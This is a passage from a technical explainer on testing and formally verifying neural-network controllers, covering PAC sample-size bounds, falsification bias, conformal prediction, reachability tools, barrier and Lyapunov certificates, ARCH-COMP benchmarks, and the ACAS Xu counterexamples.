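An engineer who cannot identify the true rule can still ask how often a rule that fits the data will be wrong. A rule's error is the probability that it gives the wrong verdict on a new random run. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* calls a rule approximately correct if its error is at most ε. A learner is probably approximately correct if it produces such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ. This assumes that the recorded runs and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution.

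For a finite class H that contains |H| rules, the necessary number of runs follows in four steps:

1. A rule with an error above ε gives the correct verdict on one random run with a probability below 1 − ε.
2. It therefore gives the correct verdict on m independent runs with a probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εm</sup>.
3. The class contains at most |H| such bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m runs is at most |H| · e<sup>−εm</sup>.
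4. This chance is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For Roy and Huang's 5.1 million formulas, 369 independent runs are enough for an error of 5% and a risk of 5%. The natural logarithms of 5.1 million and 1/0.05 are about 15.44 and 3.00, and their sum divided by 0.05 is about 368.8. If one of these formulas fits all 369 runs, then with 95% confidence it gives the wrong verdict on at most 5% of new runs.

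With ten runs, the same formula bounds the error at 184%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Using (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> directly, without the rounding in step 2, lowers the bound to 84%, which is still too high to be useful. By this direct calculation, ten runs guarantee an error of at most 50% only if the class contains no more than 51 rules.

The logarithm gives a reason to prefer short formulas. There are fewer of them, so it is less likely that one fits by luck. For a class of 200 formulas, the required number falls from 369 to 166. But the engineer must choose the class before looking at the data. If she tries millions of long formulas and then reports a short one she would not have considered otherwise, the figure of 166 doesn't apply.

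A rule with a real-valued threshold belongs to an infinite class, so ln |H| is infinite. Bounds for such classes use the VC dimension instead, which is the largest number of runs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "fails at speed c or above", the VC dimension is 1. These rules can label a single run as either a failure or a pass, but none of them can label a run at 18 a failure and a run at 25 a pass.

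*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses such a bound for safety certificates. In the notation above, with d for the VC dimension, it is

m ≥ (5/ε) · (ln(4/δ) + d · ln(40/ε)).

For a rule with a single threshold, 1,107 runs are enough to keep the risk of an error rate above 5% to at most 5%. A box that sets a lower and an upper limit for each of seven inputs has a VC dimension of 14, and the same bound gives about 9,800 runs. Fewer runs may be enough in practice, because the bound has to cover the least favourable class with the same dimension. If the true rule is a threshold and an engineer always places the estimate at the lowest speed at which a run has failed, about 60 runs are enough.

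### Runs from a search are not a random sample

A falsifier violates the assumption of independent draws, because it uses the scores of earlier runs to steer towards failures instead of sampling from normal use. Three hundred failing runs from one search may therefore all be small variations of the same failure.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) explains that falsifiers tend to converge on one failing run, such as the most extreme or the most likely one. It illustrates the problem of several failure types with an artificial system whose state follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system fails if the state is above 5 or below −5. A search that moves toward higher values will find only failures above 5, and the rule "the system fails if the state is above 5" will fit all the data but miss half of the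 failures.

A search can also make an irrelevant input look important. Suppose it keeps the brake at zero because that raised the score early on. Every failing run it finds will then have the brake at zero, even if braking would have made no difference.

Random sampling would avoid this bias, but it finds rare failures slowly. In the artificial system, only about one random run in 1.7 million fails. Delecki and colleagues instead sample failing runs in proportion to their likelihood, using several sampling processes that start in different places. They used ten processes of 1,000 samples each for a pendulum that a neural network keeps upright. The method covers the failures better than a single search, but it needs the derivatives of the simulation, including the controller, so it is unsuitable for a true black box. It would also still miss any type of failure that none of the processes reaches.

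The share of a search's runs that fail also shows little about how often the system fails in use. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* calls this share the failure rate and distinguishes it from the probability of failure. Kundu and colleagues found 50 crashes in 500 simulations of an F-16, and the resulting failure rate of 10% measures how well the search found crashes rather than how often the aircraft would crash in use.

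The bias does not weaken a refutation, because one permitted run that fails is enough, however the engineer found it. Runs from a search are also useful for suggesting rules, but the engineer needs new runs to find out how reliable a rule is.

### Testing a rule on fresh runs

The engineer chooses the rule before drawing random runs of kind R. If fewer than 95% of all runs of kind R fail, the chance that 59 random ones all fail is below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if all 59 do fail, she can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs of kind R fail. With 58 runs, the bound would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit for 95% confidence.

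This is far fewer than 369 because a rule the engineer fixed in advance is a class with one member, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Surgeons use the same calculation for complications that have not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula for this. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This gives 5.1% for 59 runs without an exception and 1% for 300.

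Three failures without an exception are weak evidence for a rule. Even if the engineer had fixed the rule beforehand and drawn three runs at random from those it covers, she could claim with 95% confidence only that at least 37% of such runs fail, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. In practice, she has usually derived the rule from those same three runs, so they do not test it.

If one of the 59 runs passes, the rule "all runs of kind R fail" is false. The weaker claim that at least 95% fail may still be true, but testing it with one exception allowed takes 93 runs, and the engineer has to choose this test before she sees the results. Testing many rules also raises the risk of accepting a false one. If 20 rules each hold for slightly less than 95% of their runs, the chance that at least one is accepted after a 59-run test is about 63%. Diwakaran and colleagues required each box to pass a test of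 1,300 runs, so a bad box was very unlikely to be accepted even after many attempts.

The random runs in the test must also come from a stated distribution, and the result applies only to that distribution. If the car fails from 22 metres per second upwards on most roads but stops safely from 23 metres per second on a new surface, a test that rarely includes the new surface will not reveal this exception. If R is a condition on the inputs, such as a range of speeds, the engineer can draw inputs from this range directly. If R describes the course of the run, she has to simulate ordinary random runs and keep those of kind R.

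All of this concerns runs to which the rule applies, so the engineer has to test other runs separately before claiming that they pass. If 59 random runs outside R all pass, she can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all runs outside R fail. The guaranteed confidence that both claims hold is only 90%, because each has its own 5% risk of being wrong. Adding runs just outside R also makes sense, since an inferred boundary is often slightly wrong. These extra runs can refute the rule, but she should leave them out when estimating the failure percentage because she didn't draw them at random.

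### Is the condition a cause or only a sign?

A rule can predict failures very well without identifying their cause. Suppose all three of the braking car's failures occurred on a wet road, and the run that passed at 15 metres per second was on a dry one. The rule "the car fails on a wet road" then fits these runs as well as a rule about speed. If fast runs in the test data are nearly always on wet roads, even hundreds of new runs may not distinguish the two rules.

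The engineer can separate them by changing one factor at a time and leaving everything else as it was:

| Speed | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | passes (recorded) | to be simulated |
| 22 m/s | to be simulated | fails (recorded) |

If the car still fails from a starting speed of 22 on a dry road, the water was not necessary for that failure. If it passes there and also passes from a starting speed of 15 on a wet road, neither the speed nor the water was enough on its own to cause the failure. These results apply only to the runs the engineer changed. To support a general claim about causes, she has to repeat the comparison from many random starting points.

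Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that substitute for each other, as it did with the throttle settings that Diwakaran and colleagues varied. The engineer should therefore also change several factors together. If the system has randomness, she has to simulate each combination many times and compare the failure rates.

### Choosing runs that distinguish rival rules

Random runs are an inefficient way to narrow down a version space, since most of them get the same verdict from all the remaining rules. Roy and Huang choose runs on which two rules disagree. Their method is meant for writing requirements. A person knows what behavior she wants but cannot express it in LTL, so a program proposes runs and she labels each as acceptable or not. The program works as follows:

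1. It starts with ten labelled runs and lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit them. The smallest becomes its current hypothesis.
2. It picks a rival from the list and looks for a run that satisfies one of the two formulas but not the other.
3. If there is no such run, the formulas are equivalent and the program discards the rival without asking.
4. Otherwise the person labels the run, and the program removes every formula that disagrees with the label. If this includes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
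5. It continues until no remaining rival differs from the hypothesis.

In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one stage, the program's current hypothesis is that a delivery follows every pickup. The rival hypothesis also requires that no other pickup happens in between. The program proposes the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", which satisfies the current hypothesis but not the rival. The run is labeled "not acceptable", so the rival replaces the current hypothesis.

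Roy and Huang tested this on 36 target formulas. For 20 of them, the program could propose any sequence of events, and it needed 6.2 further labels on average after the first ten. The other 16 came from four small simulated worlds, such as an office and a taxi service, where the program could propose only sequences possible in that world and needed 2.5 further labels. In the experiment where it compared all rivals, the program found a formula equivalent to the target in every run.

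So few labels are enough because one label can rule out a large share of the formulas. If every label halved the list, 23 labels would reduce 5.1 million formulas to one. The largest targets needed 20.9 labels on average, including the first ten. This is fewer than 23 partly because many of the formulas are equivalent.

The result depends on the true formula being in the searched class. This is a condition of Roy and Huang's theorem, and they met it in their experiment by setting the size limit one above the size of each target. Otherwise, the program can end with a formula that fits every label and is still wrong. This happened when they gave the program incorrect hints that restricted its search. With one type of incorrect hint, it found the target in only 74 of 100 runs with free sequences and 43 of 80 in the simulated worlds.

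The condition is harder to meet for failure rules than for requirements. A requirement usually expresses somebody's idea, and Roy and Huang chose targets that follow common patterns. Nobody designed the set of runs on which a neural network fails, and there may be no short formula for it.

The experiment also shows the limits of testing with random runs. In a faster version, the program compared the hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and often stopped too early. With free sequences, 60 random test runs exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the simulated worlds, 60 runs exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 exposed only 21. The undetected formulas gave the wrong verdict on at most about 0.2% of random runs. A test with 59 runs would have accepted nearly all of them, and the resulting claim about their error would have been correct. But random runs in these worlds rarely reach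 situations where the right and wrong formulas differ, and a failure may occur in exactly those situations.

### Can a simulator label the runs?

In Roy and Huang's experiment, a program that knew the target formula gave the answers in place of human labelers, and it never made a mistake. For a failure rule, a simulator and a monitor can take this role, because no person has to judge whether a run violates the requirement.

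This works best if the rule concerns only what the engineer can set, such as the starting state, the inputs and the disturbances, because the program can propose a combination, the simulator can compute the run, and the monitor can label it. A rule about the controller's own actions is harder to test, because the program might propose a run that the controller never produces from any starting state, such as one in which the car pushes left for 30 steps and then right. Roy and Huang solve this problem in their small worlds by searching a map of all possible runs, which has at most 154 states. Nobody has such a map for a large black-box controller, so the engineer can only sample its behavior. Roy and Huang point out that failing to find a distinguishing run in a sample does not show that two formulas are equivalent.

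The simulator must also produce the same label whenever it repeats a run. The program permanently removes a formula after one contradictory label, so a single random failure could eliminate the true rule. If the system is random, the engineer can fix the random numbers as part of the input, or simulate each run many times and learn a rule about probabilities.

The labels describe the simulator. If its brakes are stronger than the real ones, the program can find the exact rule for the simulated car, but that rule can still be wrong for the real one. The program also cannot detect an error in the requirement, whereas a person who labels runs may see that a run is unacceptable even though it meets the requirement.

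### A guarantee for the predicted labels

*Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attaches a guarantee to an inferred STL formula without assuming that the searched class contains the true formula. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that predicts a set of labels instead of a single label. For each new run, the set may contain "success", "failure", both or neither.

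The program learns a formula from one part of the data and measures how well the formula fits a second part, the calibration runs. A run fits well if its robustness is far from zero with the correct sign, and badly if it is far from zero with the wrong sign. For a new run, the program tries both labels and drops any label that would make the run fit worse than nearly all calibration runs. The remaining labels are guaranteed to include the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where the engineer chooses α.

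The guarantee requires the new run and the calibration runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but a falsifier's runs generally do not. The guarantee also holds only on average over all runs. If 5% of runs fail, a program that always outputs "success" is right 95% of the time but misses every failure. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so a useful formula must also produce sets with a single label.

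Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that places blocks in a basket, with 2,000 runs for each of two tasks. They used 60% of the runs for learning, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. In the easier task, the arm had to place one block without crossing a barrier. The learned formula requires the block to stay inside a rectangle from step 17 to step 19. It misclassified 0.5% of the test runs, compared with 1.25% for a version without conformal training.

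In the harder task, the arm had to place block A in the basket and then block B. The learned formula requires block A to stay inside a rectangle from step 24 to step 38 and has no condition on block B, but the formula misclassified only about 2.2% of the test runs. Li and colleagues conclude that block A's behavior is enough to classify runs accurately, and they regard the shorter formula as an advantage.

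That is reasonable for predicting labels in this dataset, but the formula is wrong as a description of the task. The guarantee covers only the labels, so it does not rule out this error. If the arm later began to drop block B more often, the new runs would not be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The formula would still classify a run as a success if block A was in the basket and block B was on the floor.

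## What does formal verification establish that an explanation does not?

The guarantees from random tests and conformal prediction allow a small share of errors. Formal verification allows none, but its proofs apply only to a mathematical model of the system.

### The verification problem

Let X₀ be the set of permitted starting states and W the set of permitted disturbances, such as gusts of wind. The claim to prove is:

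for every starting state in X₀ and every sequence of disturbances from W, the run of the closed loop meets the requirement φ.

The closed loop is the controller and the plant together. To state the problem, an engineer must supply a model of the plant, the controller's internals (for a neural network, its layers and weights), the requirement, and the assumptions about the environment, X₀ and W.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical problem from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. A car with a neural cruise control follows another car, which suddenly brakes. The plant model gives equations for the position, speed and acceleration of both cars. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. For 5 seconds, the gap must stay at least 10 plus 1.4 times the rear car's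 speed. The front car starts at a position between 90 and 110 and the rear car between 10 and 11, and their starting speeds can also vary slightly, so X₀ contains infinitely many states.

### Enclosing all possible states

A reachability tool computes with sets of states instead of single runs:

1. It starts with the set X₀.
2. It bounds the controller's output for all states in the current set.
3. It uses the plant model to compute a set that contains every possible next state, whatever the disturbance.
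4. It checks whether this set overlaps the unsafe states.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end of the chosen period.

Each computed set is an enclosure, which contains every state the system can reach at that step and usually some it can't, because the exact set is generally too hard to compute. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, no run reaches one.

Suppose a cart starts 8 to 10 metres from a wall, and at each step its controller moves it half of the remaining distance. With x for the distance and u for the change in distance, the system is

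u(t) = −0.5 · x(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t).

The distance halves at every step, so the cart never hits the wall. But a simple tool that keeps only a range for each quantity gets these results:

| Step | Real distances | Computed range of u | Enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 10 | – | 8 to 10 |
| 1 | 4 to 5 | −5 to −4 | 3 to 6 |
| 2 | 2 to 2.5 | −3 to −1.5 | 0 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 1 to 1.25 | −2.25 to 0 | −2.25 to 4.5 |

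After two steps the enclosure touches the wall, although no real run does. The calculation treats x and u as independent. In the first step, for example, it combines a distance of 8 with a move of 5, which the controller makes only from a distance of 10.

Keeping the dependence of the controller's output on the state removes the error, since x − 0.5x is exactly 0.5x. A neural network has no such simple formula, but tools can bound its output between two linear functions of the state, which preserves much of the dependence.

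Splitting the starting set also helps. If the tool treats 8 to 9 and 9 to 10 separately, both enclosures stay clear of the wall for two steps. Four pieces are enough for three steps, and each further step needs about three times as many. With several state variables, the numbers of pieces for each variable are multiplied together. To verify a simulated quadrotor for 5 seconds, the competition tool CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces and took about 58 minutes.

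### Proving safety with a certificate

A certificate is a function on the states whose properties rule out unsafe runs without following them step by step. For the cart, if the distance x to the wall is positive, the next distance is 0.5x, which is also positive, so the cart never reaches the wall.

A *barrier function* h generalises this argument. It is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside. Along every run that is still in the safe region, h must change at a rate of at least −αh, for some positive constant α. The value of h may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it can't become negative. (The certificates that Cao and colleagues monitored at run time are a version for random systems.)

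A *Lyapunov function* V shows that a system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and each step must reduce it by at least a fixed fraction κ:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(current state).

For the cart, V = x² works because each step reduces V by three quarters. A Lyapunov function can also prove safety. If V is at least ρ in every unsafe state, a run that starts with V below ρ can never become unsafe.

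These conditions must hold at every state in a region, which is a question for a network verifier if the controller is a neural network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how one such program works. The engineer writes the condition as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, meaning a range for each state variable. F combines the controller, the plant and the certificate. The program then proceeds as follows:

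1. It searches for a state in the box where F is not positive. If it finds one, the condition is false.
2. Otherwise, it computes a linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box. If the smallest value of this linear function is positive, so is F, and the proof is complete.
3. If not, it splits the box in two and repeats the search and the bounding on each part. Linear bounds fit better on smaller boxes.
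4. It discards every part with a positive bound. When none are left, it has proved the condition.

A function with a single neuron shows why splitting works. Let

F(x) = 0.2 − 0.5x + max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1.

The term max(0, x) is a ReLU, a common type of neuron. The true minimum of F is 0.2. Replacing the neuron with 0 gives a valid lower bound of 0.2 − 0.5x, but this falls to −0.3 at x = 1, which is too low to prove the condition. After a split at 0, the neuron is always off in the left half, where F is 0.2 − 0.5x, and always on in the right half, where F is 0.2 + 0.5x. Both are at least 0.2, which proves the condition. The program could also have replaced the neuron with 0.5x, another valid lower bound, and reached 0.2 without splitting. The program's tasks include choosing good slopes for such bounds.

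Alpha-beta-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Disturbances are extra inputs, each with its own range. A Lyapunov condition usually holds only where V is below ρ, and this region is rarely a box. Li and colleagues therefore have the program check, for every state in a surrounding box, that either V is at least ρ, or V falls as required and the next state is still in the box.

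A state that violates the condition shows that the certificate V is invalid, but it doesn't show that the system is unsafe. V may rise at a state from which every run is safe, and a different function might still work. Engineers often train the certificate as a neural network together with the controller, and can include the verifier's bounds in the training. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, training with these bounds produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

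### Proved, counterexample or unknown

A verification tool can return one of three results. "Proved" means no run allowed by the model breaks the requirement. "Counterexample" means the tool found a specific run that breaks it. Because rounding errors can make a simulation inaccurate, the competition tool CORA recomputes a failing simulation with enclosures, which are sets guaranteed to contain the true states, before it reports a violation. "Unknown" means time ran out or the enclosures were too loose to decide, so the system may be safe or unsafe.

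All three answers occurred in the 2026 competition, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. The table gives a selection:

| System | State variables | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Quadrotor that must reach and hold a height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, one got "unknown" |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a counterexample |
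| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | Two tools proved it, one got "unknown" |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |

The number of state variables does not determine how hard verification is. The cart-pole system has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds has to follow 500 decisions, and the enclosures grow along the way. CORA succeeded only after reducing the range of each starting variable to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. Simulations of the docking spacecraft look stable, but CORA's enclosures grow uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which sets a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's position. JuliaReach could prove the requirement after halving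 the range of starting velocities.

All the networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The verdicts hardly changed from 2025 to 2026, although JuliaReach now needs 14 minutes instead of 40 for the double pendulum. Li and colleagues work through code examples with only one or two state variables.

### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Tools can verify much larger networks when they examine the network in isolation. The resulting proof relates the network's inputs to its outputs in a single evaluation. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its advice originally came from a large table, and researchers compressed an early version about 1,000-fold into 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each. The possible outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the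 left or right. Ten properties of these networks became a standard test, which *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes as 186 separate problems.

One of the properties is that the system commands a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this does not establish whether the turn comes early enough or whether the next advisory undoes it. Bak and Tran therefore examined the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system.

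They rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the networks. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so the program can run the network on each one instead of analysing its layers. It starts from all near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. For each, it computes the states that could have come one second earlier and keeps those in which the network would have given the advisory needed for that transition. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or it reaches a permitted start, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. When it finds such a start, it replays the run with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay is safe, it makes the grid finer.

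The search usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but it was too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into that path.

When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. This proof does not cover the original networks, so a manufacturer who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The program also found a near-collision under the original networks at 964.1 feet per second, when it searched speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

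In 150 million random simulations at constant relative altitude, no near-collision occurred when the controlled aircraft flew faster than 452.3 feet per second. The backward search found one at 881.6 feet per second, also at constant relative altitude. The rule "near-collisions happen only below 453 feet per second" would have fitted all the simulation data, but it is false.

### Checking the network against a proven envelope

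Reachability tools can check only a fixed period of operation, but a cruise control must be safe however long the trip is. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids this limit by dividing the proof in two. It starts with a control envelope, which specifies the permitted actions in each state. An existing proof shows that any controller that takes only permitted actions stays safe forever. The second part is to prove that the network always chooses a permitted action, which requires reasoning only about single evaluations of the network.

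For the cart, the envelope could permit any move shorter than the remaining distance. Every controller that obeys this rule keeps the cart off the wall, so verifying a network only requires proving that its output always stays within this limit, without analyzing its behavior over time.

The conditions for aircraft are nonlinear, but most network verifiers accept only linear ones. Mosaic, an algorithm by Teuber and colleagues, approximates the nonlinear conditions with linear pieces and passes these to an existing verifier. Some of the violations the verifier reports are spurious because of the approximation, so Mosaic checks each one against the exact condition and discards the spurious ones.

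They applied this to networks that issue climb and descent advisories, with a separate network for each previous advisory. They considered only intruders in level flight. For the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend", Mosaic proved that no new advisory leads to a near-collision, leaving aside the message "clear of conflict". Each proof took about 20 minutes. Mosaic found violations for each of the other six networks. In one case, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb, and a near-collision followed six seconds later.

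For these six networks, Mosaic listed every region of the input space that contains a violation, rather than stopping at the first violation. Each list contains between 5,259 and 49,428 regions and took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours to produce. The lists guarantee that there are no violations anywhere else in the inputs examined, which a rule inferred from examples cannot do. But a list of 49,428 regions is too long to serve as an explanation. An engineer would still need a short rule that describes the regions, and could then check the rule against the complete list.

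*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes another way to connect a network to something already trusted, in this case the original advisory table. A verifier compares the network with the table, one small box of inputs at a time. Where the two may disagree, the aircraft stores the table's entry and uses it instead of the network's advice. The safety of the combined system then depends on the table.

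### Proving or refuting a failure rule

Checking the rule "every run from region R fails" is itself a verification problem, with R in place of X₀ and the negation of the requirement in place of φ. For the mountain car, if the enclosures for all starting positions between −0.45 and −0.40 stay below 0.45 in steps 0 to 109, every run from that interval fails. If even one run from that interval reaches the goal in time, the rule is false.

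If the requirement is to avoid unsafe states, the tool can prove the rule by finding a step at which the whole enclosure is unsafe. Suppose a faulty controller moves the cart by 1.2 times the remaining distance. The simple range calculation puts the cart between −4 and 0.4 after one step. This does not prove that the cart always hits the wall, because part of the range is positive. Splitting the starting set at 9 gives ranges of −2.8 to −0.6 and −3 to −0.8. Both are entirely negative, so the cart hits the wall in every run.

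When there are disturbances such as wind, the engineer has to decide what the rule means. It could mean that every run from R fails whatever the wind does, or only that for every start in R, some wind causes a failure. Only the first, much stronger claim implies that the next run from R will fail.

Diwakaran and colleagues tested their boxes of failing inputs with random runs, which can miss rare exceptions. A proof that every run starting in a region R fails would rule out such exceptions. If a verification tool can also prove that every run starting outside R passes, then R contains exactly the starting points that fail.

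### Proving an explanation of the controller's output

Verification can also support an explanation of a single decision. LIME, SHAP and similar methods estimate which inputs mattered, without a guarantee. A verified explanation is a set E of inputs with a provable property. Suppose a network N receives the values v and chooses action c. E explains this choice if

for every input x that agrees with v on E, N(x) = c.

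As long as the inputs in E keep their values, the controller takes the same action, whatever values the other inputs take. A verifier can check this by searching for a case where the inputs in E keep their values but the action changes.

To find a small E, a program starts with all inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the action cannot change, the input stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again. The result is minimal, because freeing any other input would allow a different action. Trying the inputs in a different order may give a smaller set.

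*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extended this to whole runs, where E must force every action in the run. The plant's rules help because they connect one step to the next. If a robot's target does not move, fixing its position at the first step fixes it at all later ones. The rules also exclude some apparent alternatives. A different sensor reading at step 5 might change the action, but it is irrelevant if no state at step 4 could have led to it.

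The test used a robot that moves through a simulated grid and has eight inputs per step. Runs and partial runs had up to 14 steps. When the program explained each step separately, an explanation contained 34 inputs on average. When it used the plant's rules and went through the steps in order, the average fell to 18. Both methods took about a second. A search for the smallest possible explanation took 39 seconds on average but needed only 7 inputs.

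More recent methods can handle much larger networks, though they explain single decisions rather than runs. The method in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) works on image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. It lets the free inputs vary only within a limited range and accounts for verifier timeouts. In the paper's example with nine inputs, the verifier proves that the first five can vary together without changing the output. For the sixth, it finds a change that alters the output, and for the seventh, it times out. The usual definition would include both the sixth and seventh inputs in the explanation without distinguishing them, but this method labels the seventh "unknown".

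An engineer may care most about one particular mistake. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, use the example of a stop sign that a network might misclassify as a 60 km/h limit. Their program selects the pixels that most affect this confusion and proves that changing them by a limited amount does not make the network misclassify the sign as the speed limit. This method varies the selected inputs and fixes the rest, while Bassan and colleagues do the reverse.

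All of these guarantees concern the network's output, not the violation. If a lander fires the wrong engine and misses the pad, a verified explanation can show that the lander's height and speed forced that choice, but not whether another choice would have prevented the miss.

### What a proof leaves open

A certificate gives a reason why runs succeed, such as a quantity that falls at every step, but verification gives no comparable reason why a run fails. In one of the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the end, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π, two numbers for the same direction. They call this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. They got the idea from reading the trace, since the program supplied only the run. To test it, they would have to remove the jump and see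 whether the aircraft still came too close. An "unknown" result provides even less, since it comes with no run to examine.

The model can also differ from the real system enough to reverse the result. In one competition benchmark, a pendulum must be within a certain range of angles after half a second. Three tools proved this for a controller that updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and in that model it found a run in which the pendulum misses the range. Both results can be correct because they concern different systems, so an engineer who builds one of the controllers cannot rely on a result for the other.

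Assumptions about people matter in the same way. In an aircraft benchmark from the competition, the pilot can follow an advisory with different accelerations. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a near-collision for one who always chooses the worst. The two proofs by Teuber and colleagues assume that the intruding aircraft flies level. When they allowed it to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for both networks they had proved safe.

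The way a proof is calculated can also limit what it guarantees. Bak and Tran checked for near-collisions only once per second, so their proof does not rule out one between checks. They also point out that rounding errors in computer arithmetic can invalidate the guarantees of some network verifiers.

A proof is only as useful as its requirement. A proof that the cruise control keeps its distance for 5 seconds doesn't cover the sixth second. In the double pendulum benchmark, the tools proved the "less robust" controller correct and found a counterexample for the "more robust" one, but the more robust controller had to stay within narrower limits. The verdicts therefore don't show which controller is better. A requirement can also be so badly written that meeting it means little, as with the vacuous passes at IBM, in which part of the formula had no effect.

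## Can a controller be verified when only its inputs and outputs are visible?

An engineer who buys a neural controller from a supplier may not get the layers and weights that most proofs about it require.

Suppose she tests the cart's controller at 1,000 distances from the wall, and it always moves the cart half of the remaining distance. A second controller could behave identically at those distances but move the cart 20 metres at an untested distance of 9.137 metres. Her records would be the same for both controllers, so they alone cannot show that she has the safe one. Even a million tests could not show this if one permitted input remained untested.

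If the controller has memory, testing every input once does not verify it, because its response may depend on earlier inputs. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) describes a machine that works like a combination lock. The right input moves it one state further, and any other input sends it back to the start. The fault is that the machine gets stuck in the last state. With ten possible inputs and seven states, the code has six digits. A tester who has tried all but one of the million codes still cannot rule out that the remaining one leads to the fault. Someone who knows the code can demonstrate the fault in 16 steps, by entering the six digits and then showing that none of the ten inputs works any more.

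To conclude anything about untested inputs, the engineer has to add an assumption about the system or about how people will use it.

### Random sampling

Statistical verification assumes that the test runs and future runs are independent draws from the same distribution. Under that assumption, an engineer who sees no violation in 2,995 random runs can claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of runs fail. The calculation is the same as for the 59 runs that test a failure rule.

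The number of runs needed depends on the failure rate being ruled out, not on how many inputs the controller has or how complicated it is. A limit of 0.01% takes 29,956 runs, and a limit of one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Even 0.1% may be too high, since a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day could have 100 failures a day at that rate.

The choice of input distribution can matter more than the number of runs. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of a yearly competition for falsification tools, with random testing as a baseline. In one example, a simulated car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 during the first 20 seconds. Random testing had ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each and never broke the limit. These 15,000 runs support a failure rate of at most 0.02% for inputs drawn in this way. But the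 car does break the limit at full throttle without braking, which a real driver might well do. Random testing missed this because random throttle settings hardly ever stay near the maximum for long enough.

### A limit on how fast outputs change

Suppose the engineer knows a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that changing the input by a distance d changes the robustness of the run by at most L · d. A test with robustness r then proves that every input closer than r/L also passes, because the robustness cannot fall to zero within that distance.

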